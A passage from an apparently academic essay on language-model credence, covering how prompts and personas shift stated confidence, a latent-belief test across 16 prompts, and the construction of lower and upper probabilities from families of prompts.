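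The template itself also affects confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident and significantly worse calibrated when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message brought calibration back to about the level of base models. The user's message is therefore the better place for the answer when someone needs accurate probabilities. But as with other gains in calibration, the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the model's credence.

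One could instead treat the most common context as normal. This is a sensible convention for evaluating a product, because it predicts the confidence that most users see, but it doesn't identify the model's own credence. Suppose a model gives a claim 80 per cent in one company's app and 60 per cent in another's. If the second app overtook the first in popularity, the model's credence would, by this standard, fall from 80 to 60 per cent without any change to its weights.

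### What changes when the model plays a role

Role-play may change what a model reports without changing the state behind the report. Xu and colleagues tested whether it changes the reports. They told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, to adopt the persona of an expert in a subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Each model answered multiple-choice science questions and separately estimated how many it could get right. All three models reported higher confidence as the expert than as the layman, but their accuracy remained similar.

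The prompt seems to have changed the model's reported confidence without changing its knowledge, but it may also have changed the question. Xu and colleagues adapted the test from research in which people estimate how well *others* will do, and they score the persona as another person. A low estimate for the layman could therefore be a reasonable prediction about laymen. In that case, it is odd that the model then answered as well in the role as without it. It would be cleaner to ask the model for the probability of a fixed claim, such as the one about the Rio Grande, under each role.

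In an earlier test, reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that beginning prompts with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" made minimal difference to stated confidence, ECE and AUROC. These roles describe only a manner and don't imply that the speaker knows more or less about the subject, which may be why the result differs from that of Xu and colleagues. The scores may also have had little room to move, since with a plain prompt most were already between 80 and 100 per cent. Both studies used models that are now old.

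Sturgeon and colleagues went beyond the models' reports by using *truth probes*, the small classifiers mentioned earlier that read a model's internal activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, and tested false claims that each character would have believed. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time, but changed its internal representation of truth only slightly. Even training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the false claims' scores by only 0.05. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, which can make a model malicious in general, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

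These results partly support the comparison with an actor. Role-play had some internal effect, since for all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have believed scored higher relative to other false claims. But the probes don't measure degree of confidence, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

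Looking inside the model doesn't remove the need for a neutral prompt either. The activations still depend on the input, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting shifts the probes' absolute scores, so they report differences and rescaled scores instead. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. Generic information mostly kept its status, while information relevant to the conversation could change. A stable internal reading is therefore more plausible for general knowledge than for the topic of the conversation.

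### Whose credence it would be

Looking for a neutral prompt assumes that the believer exists before the prompt. Keeling and Street assume this when they suppose that a model's credences, if it has any, are encoded in its weights. Several philosophers think the weights are the wrong place to look for a believer. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people interact with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are bound to the memory of a conversation. He uses the prefix "quasi" to discuss their behaviour without deciding whether they have real minds.

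Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to be described coherently. The last reason matters most for credence. If the same weights produce 55 per cent confidence in one context and 95 per cent in another, the weights may determine how confidence depends on context without determining a single level of confidence.

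Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. If the software switches to another model halfway through a conversation, and confidence in a claim jumps from 70 to 90 per cent at the switch, Chalmers would attribute both figures to one quasi-agent. Beckmann and Butlin would attribute them to two minds, because the new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to reprocess the conversation from the beginning.

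If each conversation is a separate believer, then putting a question in three wordings to three fresh conversations means asking three believers. Their answers of 55, 70 and 95 per cent don't contradict one another, and no neutral prompt is necessary, because the prompt helped make each believer. But the differences still need explaining. The three believers have the same weights and almost the same evidence, so they ought to nearly agree. If they don't, at least some of them are responding to something other than evidence.

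Beckmann and Butlin also consider two views on which the believer is a character. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind lasts only as long as one character remains active in one conversation, so switching from the assistant to a very different character starts a new mind. On the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a given character, and the same assistant is present in every conversation where that character appears.

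Some evidence suggests that a model's character depends on more than the text of the conversation. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim that it was conscious, and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. Researchers could use such edits to keep the character fixed while they vary the wording of a question. If the model's confidence still varied, a change of character could not be the cause.

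On the model-persona view, one mind must be able to hold contradictory beliefs, since two users may tell the assistant incompatible things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is a reasonable defence when the users have supplied different information, but it doesn't cover two wordings of a question that carry the same information. The assistant's credence is therefore as hard to identify as that of the weights.

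## Does one underlying degree of belief predict a model's answers to different prompts?

Researchers would not need a neutral prompt if a model's answers to many ordinary prompts were consistent enough to infer a common degree of belief from them. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts to look for such a *latent belief* in nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. A single number per case predicted answers well for the strongest models but poorly for the weakest. How much we can learn from this about prompt-dependent confidence depends on what the prompts had in common and which biases the statistical model could account for.

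### Sixteen questions about each case

The test covers three kinds of judgement, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on a profile from a US health survey. The second uses Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript from one player's point of view and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, the model judges whether one version of a social science survey experiment produced a higher average response than the other.

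For every case, each model answered 16 prompts, writing out its reasoning before each answer. In the kidney cases, the prompts asked for the following.

| Output | Number of prompts | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease |
| Ordinal judgement | 2 | A choice from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges |
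| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to recommend screening |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, given a rule to do so if the probability is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent |
| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and otherwise loses 1 |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Whether to screen, if missing a sick patient costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy one |

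The thresholds, bets and error penalties are matched, so someone with a single credence who maximises expected value should give the same answer to all three versions. With a credence of p, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 has an expected value of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, screening is also the better choice when p is above one third.

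### Inferring the hidden number

Smolin and Wilder give each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × (log odds of z)

The intercept α_j measures how readily the model says yes to that prompt in general, and the slope β_j measures how sharply its decision depends on z. The slope must be positive, so a higher z makes yes more likely. The model's *decision threshold* for the prompt is −α_j/β_j, the log odds of z at which yes and no are equally likely.

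Suppose a bet has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 3. The threshold is then z = 0.42, and the model accepts the bet 25 per cent of the time when z is one third and 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.6. With the same threshold and a slope of 0.5, those rates would be 46 and 59 per cent. The latent belief would still affect the decision but be of little use for predicting it.

The ordinal judgements follow a similar equation with several thresholds, one for each step up the scale. The stated probability scatters around z, as described earlier. The statistical model treats the 16 outputs as independent once z is fixed, so z must account for any tendency of a language model that accepts a bet on a patient to also recommend screening that patient.

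Smolin and Wilder used about 64 per cent of the cases to estimate the intercepts, the slopes and the overall distribution of z, and another 16 per cent to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three probability judgements. For example, if a model that follows the stated rules screens a patient at the 5 and 10 per cent thresholds but not at 20 or 33.3, z is probably between 0.10 and 0.20, and the model should state a probability in that range. They also used the three judgements to predict the decisions.

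### How well it predicts

The main measure is *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. It extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose gently with z, while strong models' chance rose steeply around a threshold.

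The intercepts in the earlier decomposition of log odds absorb the prompt effects. High concordance therefore means that sampling error and the interaction between case and prompt are small compared with the differences between cases, as the single-credence reading requires.

A stricter test removes the separate intercepts and slopes. Smolin and Wilder replaced them with one equation for every threshold, bet and cost prompt,

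log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of τ)

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They could then fit the equation to two kinds of instruction and predict decisions under the third, such as bets. They also predicted decisions in a domain that they had left out of the fit, and combined both tests. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below that of the original test. I find this better evidence for a common belief than the main result, because a model that treated bets in its own peculiar way could no longer have a special intercept for them.

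In the best models, a single stated probability did almost as well as all the other outputs together. Smolin and Wilder measured how far each raised concordance above 0.5, then calculated the stated probability's gain as a share of the gain from the other outputs. For example, if the other outputs raised concordance to 0.90 and the stated probability alone raised it to 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. The actual share for the best models was over 90 per cent, so asking them 15 further questions added little. In weaker models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of the other outputs.

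Giving each case a second latent number made no detectable difference, and neither did replacing the straight-line equations with flexible curves. This counts against the idea that a model has one level of confidence for reports and an unrelated one for bets. It is weaker evidence against an indeterminate credence. In Levi's example, the sign of such a credence is that someone declines both a bet on a hypothesis and a bet against it, but these prompts offered only bets on the event. A model that was cautious because its credence ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore seem to have a high threshold for betting. If the range were about equally wide in every case, the intercepts would account for the caution, and adding a second number would make no difference.

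### Biases that the intercepts absorb

The main test can show high concordance even when the prompt bias is large. For example, a model may give an event 60 per cent but decline a bet on it at 2 to 1, which looks incoherent. If the model declines every such bet until its stated probability passes 70 per cent, the intercept adjusts for that threshold and the model's bets can still be predicted very accurately.

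Smolin and Wilder looked for these biases by comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's fitted thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. In weaker models, the thresholds differed systematically between the three ways of presenting the same decision and were often higher for bets. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

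A higher threshold for bets might reflect caution about losses rather than a different belief. If a lost point counts 1.5 times as much as a gained one, the bet at 2 to 1 is worth accepting only if the chance of winning is above 43 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports risk aversion in every model it tested, based on which contracts the models accepted. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains more generally that different combinations of beliefs and losses can account for the same choice.

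The *scale* of z also rests on an assumption, because the stated probability is defined to equal z on average. A model that states 80 per cent whenever its credence is 0.6 would therefore receive a z of 0.8. This is the identification problem again, with the stated probability as the zero point. The instructed thresholds do not necessarily reveal where the model's own 20 per cent lies. Every prompt asks for reasoning first, so a model told to screen at 20 per cent can write down an estimate and compare it with that number. An inflated estimate would then affect both the decision and the stated probability. Agreement between them is evidence that the model reaches similar estimates in different tasks, but those estimates could share a bias.

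The decisions also reveal little about high credences, because no instructed threshold is above 33.3 per cent. A model that followed the instructions would say yes to all 12 threshold, bet and cost prompts whether its credence was 0.5 or 0.9. This matters more for Werewolf, where the player in question was a werewolf in 48 per cent of the test cases, than for kidney disease, which 18 per cent of the test patients had.

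### What stays fixed between the prompts

All 16 prompts contain an identical patient profile or game transcript and differ only in the instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone rewrote the profile, or asked a trivia question in several wordings with no evidence attached. It also doesn't contradict Kim and Kang's large shifts in token confidence, since it measures answers that follow written reasoning. But it is more demanding than a paraphrase test in one respect, because asking for a probability and offering a bet differ more than two phrasings of the same request do. The answers were still consistent with each other.

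The shared evidence could also explain the fit. If 16 doctors read the same patient's file and each answered one of the questions, their answers would predict one another fairly well, because they all know that age and diabetes raise the risk of kidney disease. A single z per patient would fit their answers, but it would describe the risk based on the file, and no doctor would need to hold exactly that credence. More capable models might score higher because each of their answers follows the evidence more closely.

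To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether a model's mistakes are correlated across prompts. For example, they could test whether a model that overestimates one patient's risk when asked for a number also accepts bets on that patient that the evidence doesn't support. The 16 doctors would share only the mistakes that their training or the file encouraged. Comparing answers about the same case, with the evidence held constant, addresses a similar question.

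### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder made such a comparison with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. They asked each model to reason about how likely the event was, without requesting a number, and sampled five pieces of reasoning per case. They then asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning and sampled five separate replies, giving 750 replies per model and domain.

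Typically, about half of the variance within a case was associated with differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the 25 replies about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a half share means that these differences contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points and sampling after the reasoning contributes another 7 (7² + 7² ≈ 10²). The share alone doesn't show how much the replies vary overall.

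A further experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each. Outputs that followed one piece of reasoning still somewhat predicted the outputs that followed another piece about the same case. Predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially, when both sets of outputs followed the same reasoning.

Shared evidence, like the doctors' shared file, can't explain that improvement, because the evidence about the case was the same in both conditions. Something in the reasoning makes the stated probability and the decisions move together. It may only be the wording, since reasoning that ends by calling Jamie's silence suspicious could push every later answer in the same direction. But we would also expect this pattern if the model formed a belief while reasoning, just as a person who thinks a question through and reaches a view would answer later questions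 in line with it.

The result fits Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that the believer is the model as it runs in a single conversation. It also means the main results could understate how consistent a model is after it has reasoned once. In the main experiment, each of the 16 outputs followed its own reasoning, so the z for a case pools 16 lines of reasoning that may have reached somewhat different conclusions.

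### What a decision adds to the stated probability

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs suggest. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) worked out more exact conditions for a stated probability to be the belief behind a decision. These conditions allow for some randomness in the decisions and don't assume which outcomes the model prefers. Smolin and Wilder built on them (Wilder is an author of both papers).

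Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They sampled 200 cases per task and repeated each five times. The model stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

One requirement is that the decision should contain no information about the patient's true state beyond the stated probability. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, for example, those it diagnoses with the condition should be no more likely to have it than the rest. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this requirement. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true state from the stated probability, then added the decision as a second predictor. This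 reduced the mean squared error by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 per cent, and smallest for fever, at 2 per cent.

The other requirement is that as the stated probability of a medical condition rises, decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient has it. The choices clearly met this requirement in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six were compatible with either a flat or a rising relationship, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated the requirement.

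The failures of the first condition are compatible with the later finding that one belief predicts nearly everything, because a single credence reported with error would produce the same failures. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in heart disease for half its patients and 0.4 for the other half, but noise leads it to state 30 per cent for all of them. It diagnoses only the patients for whom its credence is 0.4. If its credences are accurate, 40 per cent of the patients it diagnoses have the disease, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The decision therefore provides information about the disease that the stated probability does not, even though both come from the same credence.

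If noise is the reason, the decision should add less to an estimate based on many outputs. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the check with z inferred from all 16 outputs and found an average violation below 5 per cent for highly capable models. Their percentage is relative to how common the condition is, so it isn't comparable with the reductions in squared error. Their estimate of z also includes the decision being tested, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

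Yamin and colleagues also varied how they asked for a probability. One version told the model that it would be scored by squared error, a rule under which stating its true credence gives the best expected score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the new wording changed the stated probabilities about as much as repeating the original prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities changed substantially more.

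### Predictable answers and incoherent probabilities

A model can pass these decision tests even though its probabilities break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues tested the averaging constraint discussed earlier, which requires a model's probability that a patient has a disease to equal the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning each possible value of a further fact about the patient. The language models usually violated this constraint by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did, and no model was consistently best.

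Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied the same kind of failure in how models revise probabilities after new evidence. They measured how far each revision was from the one Bayes' rule requires, which they call the *information processing gap*. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian revisions, while others led to revisions that seemed to follow a learned heuristic and often worked better on practical tasks.

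Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probability estimates about the world are wrong, which would explain why departing from Bayes' rule can help. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 20 per cent, and estimates that a symptom occurs in 90 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Bayes' rule then implies a probability of 69 per cent for a patient with the symptom. If the symptom's true rates are 50 and 25 per cent, the right answer is 33 per cent. A model that directly answers 40 per cent is inconsistent with its own estimates but much closer to the truth. It could also state 40 per cent reliably, accept bets accordingly and do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test, which covers one claim given one fixed body of evidence.

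That test also doesn't compare a claim with its denial, so a model could do well on it and still fail the negation test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests relationships of this kind. Across separate conversations, models' probabilities often did not add up to 1 over a full set of alternatives, were lower for a broader claim than for a narrower one, or changed when only the description changed. Within one dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. That is a less demanding test, because a model with its earlier answer of 70 per cent in its context can subtract it from 100 to get the figure for the denial.

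Predictions can also be good even when a model's answers often violate the rules of probability. Suppose a model's stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, and the predictions account for 80 per cent of the variance. The remaining errors still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If errors of that size are independent, the probabilities of a claim and its denial would typically miss a total of 100 by about 13 points. The predictions could therefore put the cases in largely the right order even though hardly any pair of probabilities added up to exactly 100.

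Greater capability may not remove the incoherence, despite the trend in Smolin and Wilder's results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models without post-training, larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more consistently. In *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were better at inferring a hidden state from evidence, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would follow from it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' revisions got worse over long interactions in games. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions and leave longer tasks to future work.

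A latent-variable test could also cover several related claims. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) does part of this by inferring whether a model's belief is "structured" from its answers about a fact and its neighbours, but its hidden state is a category rather than a degree of belief. To test for a coherent credence, researchers could infer z from bets on a claim and use 1 − z to predict bets on its denial, without fitting a new intercept. They could then add evidence and check whether the revised z still predicts both.

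## How are lower and upper probabilities built from a family of prompts?

The lower and upper probabilities of an answer are the lowest and highest probabilities that any prompt in the family produces for it. Researchers who doubt that a single latent belief can summarize a model's varying probabilities can use this interval to keep the spread. The interval's width is hard to interpret because it depends on how many prompts the researcher tried and on the worst of them.

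### From three prompts to a credal set

Before collecting any replies, the researcher has to fix the question, the prompts that count as asking it, and a list of answers that covers every possibility without overlap. Each prompt then has to produce a probability distribution over those answers. Suppose the question is which of three rivers is longest, and three prompts produce these invented distributions.

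| | Indus | Rio Grande | Danube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lower probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Lower probabilities do not add up like ordinary ones. The probability that the longest river is either the Rio Grande or the Danube is 0.4 under prompt 1, 0.6 under prompt 2 and 0.5 under prompt 3, so its lower probability is 0.4. Adding the lower probabilities of the two rivers gives only 0.3, because the Rio Grande gets its lowest value from prompt 3 and the Danube gets its lowest value from prompts 1 and 2.

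Many researchers also include every weighted average of the three prompts' distributions. The resulting set is called the *convex hull*. If each distribution is a point on a graph, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, prove that including the averages does not change the lower and upper probabilities, since an average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged. As with the urn of coloured balls, the bounds lose some of the information in the set. The Indus is at least 0.2 more probable than the Danube under every prompt, and so under every average, but the bounds alone also allow 0.4 for the Indus and 0.3 for each of the others.

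The probabilities that a model states for rival answers often do not add up to 1. If a model gives the three rivers 70, 50 and 20 per cent, dividing by the total rescales these to 50, 36 and 14. This large change directly affects the bounds. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) avoid rescaling by asking the model for betting prices that sum to exactly one dollar, and repeating the request until they do.

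The list must also consist of whole answers rather than single words. In an example from Manchingal and colleagues, five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were given a passage about Diwali and asked what families make for the event. The probability of "special" as the first word ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, largely because some versions were more likely to capitalize it. When the researchers grouped complete answers by meaning, all five versions gave the correct meaning a probability between 0.78 and 0.87. Changing the prompt could easily create the same false appearance of disagreement.

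### Choosing an answer from a set

Suppose naming the right river earns one point and naming a wrong one earns nothing. Someone with a single credence for each river would name the most probable one. In a credal set, the most probable river can differ from one probability function to another, and there are several rules for choosing a river when it does.

*Interval dominance* rules out an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. The Danube never gets more than 0.3 and the Indus never gets less than 0.4, so the Danube is ruled out. The Rio Grande can reach 0.5, so it stays. *E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed, keeps every answer that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The Indus is best under prompts 1 and 3 and the Rio Grande under prompt 2, so this rule keeps the same two rivers. *Maximin* chooses the answer with the highest lower probability,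 which is the Indus at 0.4.

Interval dominance is the most cautious of the usual rules, and it can keep an answer that isn't the most probable under any prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the Indus 0.5, the Rio Grande 0.4 and a third river 0.1, and another gives them 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. The Indus is the most probable under both prompts, so E-admissibility keeps only the Indus. Interval dominance also keeps the Rio Grande, because its highest probability, 0.4, is above the Indus's lowest, 0.38. A prompt that brings all of a model's probabilities closer together can cause this kind of overlap without changing the order of its answers.

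E-admissibility can depend on whether the set includes averages of the prompts' probabilities. Suppose one prompt gives the three rivers probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The Rio Grande, the second river, is not the most probable under either prompt, but it is under their equal average of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It therefore counts as a reasonable answer only if the researcher takes the convex hull instead of just the actual prompts.

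If the model may also decline to answer, the choice depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses κ points, and declining scores zero. If the answer's lower probability is P, the worst expected score from giving it is P − κ(1 − P). Manchingal and colleagues rearrange this into the rule that the model should answer when P is at least κ/(1 + κ). In the rivers example, the model should name the Indus if a mistake loses half a point, because its lower probability of 0.4 is above the threshold of one third. If a mistake loses a full point, the threshold rises to one half and the model should decline.

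### Coherence, and why it comes for free

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. The lower probability of a claim is the most that someone would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. They need not trade at prices between the two.

Prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose money. Lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three rivers fail this test, because the buyer would pay $1.20 for three tickets, only one of which can pay out $1. Upper probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 also fail, because the seller would collect $0.90 and be certain to pay out $1.

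*Coherence* also requires each price to reflect what the other prices imply. Suppose someone has lower probabilities of 0.2 for the Rio Grande, 0.1 for the Danube and 0.25 for "one of those two". These prices avoid sure loss, but they are incoherent because the person would pay a total of 30 cents for the two separate tickets but only 25 cents for a single ticket with the same payoff.

An upper probability for one river also implies a lower probability for the others. Someone who sells a ticket on the Indus for 60 cents gains 60 cents if another river is the longest and loses 40 cents if the Indus is. Buying a ticket on "the Rio Grande or the Danube" for 40 cents has the same result. An upper probability of 0.6 for the Indus therefore requires a lower probability of at least 0.4 for the other two together, which is the value the three prompts gave.

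Manchingal notes in her thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), that bounds learned from a set of predictions are always coherent. Buying a ticket at a price no higher than the lower probability has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the set. The same is true of any combination of such bets, so no combination can lose in every case. Each lower probability is also the probability under some prompt, so the other lower probabilities can't imply a higher one.

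Coherence is therefore no evidence for the imprecise reading. Three random number generators would also produce coherent bounds if each one's outputs were rescaled to add up to 1. Incoherent bounds do reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as asking about each answer separately and not rescaling. Kim and Kang's models gave around 0.8 to each of two rival answers. If a model did this under every prompt, the two lower probabilities would add up to about 1.6. Coherence is a more informative test of intervals that a model states itself, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that those intervals are coherent.

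### Why more prompts give wider intervals

Adding a prompt can widen the gap between the minimum and the maximum but never narrow it. Suppose a model has a single credence of 70 per cent in a claim, and each prompt adds a random error to the log odds, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the average range for different numbers of prompts, with the ends converted back to percentages.

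| Number of prompts | Range in standard deviations | Typical interval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 57 to 81 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 48 to 86 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 40 to 89 |

A researcher who used five prompts would probably conclude that the model considers the claim more likely true than false, but with 100 prompts the same model would seem to have no settled view on this. An interval's width alone therefore does not measure imprecision, and intervals from different studies are comparable only if they used the same number of prompts.

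Manchingal and colleagues similarly prove that adding a member to their ensembles of fine-tuned models never narrows the intervals. In a test on 500 reading questions, interval dominance left a single first token in 39 per cent of cases with two members, and in 31, 28 and 27 per cent with three, four and five. They describe their results as levelling off at four members. This levelling off is weak evidence that four are enough, because the expected range of random draws also grows fastest at the start, from 1.1 standard deviations with two draws to 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3 with three, four and five.

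Using many more prompts would help a little. If replies were spread evenly between two fixed limits, their range would average 2.3 standard deviations with five prompts, 3.1 with 20 and 3.4 with 100, approaching the distance between the limits. Five prompts can't distinguish this even spread from normally distributed noise, but 100 often could. Even then, a range that stops growing might only mean that the errors have limits.

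An interval that correctly predicts the replies to new paraphrases is no evidence of a belief, because the same success rate is expected whatever produces the replies. If all the prompts come at random from the same source, the next reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the n + 1 replies, so it falls outside the range of the n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), ignoring ties. That is one in three after five prompts and about one in ten after 20.

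A single bad paraphrase can distort the bounds more than noise does. Suppose the paraphrasing program adds a fourth prompt that mistakenly asks which river is the *shortest*, and the model gives the Indus 0.1, the Rio Grande 0.3 and the Danube 0.6. The lower probabilities become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the upper ones 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. Interval dominance and E-admissibility now keep all three rivers, and maximin switches from the Indus to the Rio Grande. The average of the four distributions still favours the Indus. But bounds are safer than averages in one respect, because adding a near-copy that gets the same reply as an existing prompt doesn't change the minimum or maximum.

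### Ways to make the bounds less fragile

*Trimming* discards the lowest and highest value for each answer before taking the bounds, which removes the influence of one bad prompt. But the remaining values can come from different prompts, so coherence is no longer guaranteed. Trimming the original three prompts leaves only the middle values, 0.5 for the Indus, 0.3 for the Rio Grande and 0.1 for the Danube. As upper probabilities these add up to 0.9, so someone who sold tickets at those prices would lose 10 cents whatever happened. Discarding whole prompts avoids this, but it requires a rule for identifying bad prompts. Checking the paraphrases for changes of meaning before seeing the replies is safer than removing extreme replies, which may be genuine.

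Using *quantiles* of the replies, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, stops the interval from growing indefinitely as prompts are added. For normal noise, the width settles at about 2.6 standard deviations, so studies with 50 and 100 prompts should get similar results. With only five prompts, these percentiles are nearly the same as the minimum and maximum. Quantiles can also be incoherent for the same reason as trimmed values, and a model with a single credence and noisy replies would still get an interval.

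*Weighting* the prompts has no effect on a minimum or maximum, because any prompt with a weight above zero stays in the set. Weights matter only if a further step uses them, such as mixing each distribution with the weighted average of them all. Mixing each of the three original distributions half and half with their equally weighted average narrows the interval for the Indus from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55. The result is always coherent, because every mixture is a probability distribution. But the interval's width depends on the mixing share, which the researcher chooses.

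A better first step is to remove sampling error by running each prompt many times and averaging its replies before taking the minimum and maximum. Suppose 20 prompts get one reply each, and sampling alone gives the replies a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The range will average 37 points even if wording has no effect. With 25 replies per prompt, the standard deviation of each average is 2 points and the range falls to about 7. Averaging doesn't remove real differences between wordings. Token probabilities for a fixed answer don't need this step.

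Removing sampling error leaves any error the wording causes, and the range of that error still grows with the number of prompts. Comparing ranges between claims is therefore more informative than looking at any single range. If the same 20 wordings give a range of 5 points for a fair coin and 40 for the three rivers, the number of prompts can't explain the difference.

### What existing studies vary

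Manchingal and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and vary the model. They train five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adapters differ in their training settings and random samples of training data, so the width of an interval reflects how much the answer depends on those differences. They acknowledge that the prompt can still be ambiguous even when all the adapters agree.

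Their system gives a single answer if interval dominance rules out all the others, and otherwise returns the set of answers that remain. On two collections of 500 multiple-choice science questions, it gave a single answer to 73 to 91 per cent of questions, and more than 90 per cent of those answers were right. In a separate comparison, corrupting the supporting fact supplied with each question lowered the share of questions with a single answer from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent, so the intervals responded to worse evidence, as they should. But averaging the outputs of the same five adapters and answering the same share of questions gave an accuracy within two percentage points of the system's. Most of the benefit seems to come from having five versions of the model, not from taking their minimum and maximum.

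They also tested the intervals against accuracy. They sorted the questions into bins by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval, then checked whether the share of right answers in each bin lay between the bin's average lower and upper probabilities. It did in 24 of 30 bins and fell below the average lower probability in the other six.

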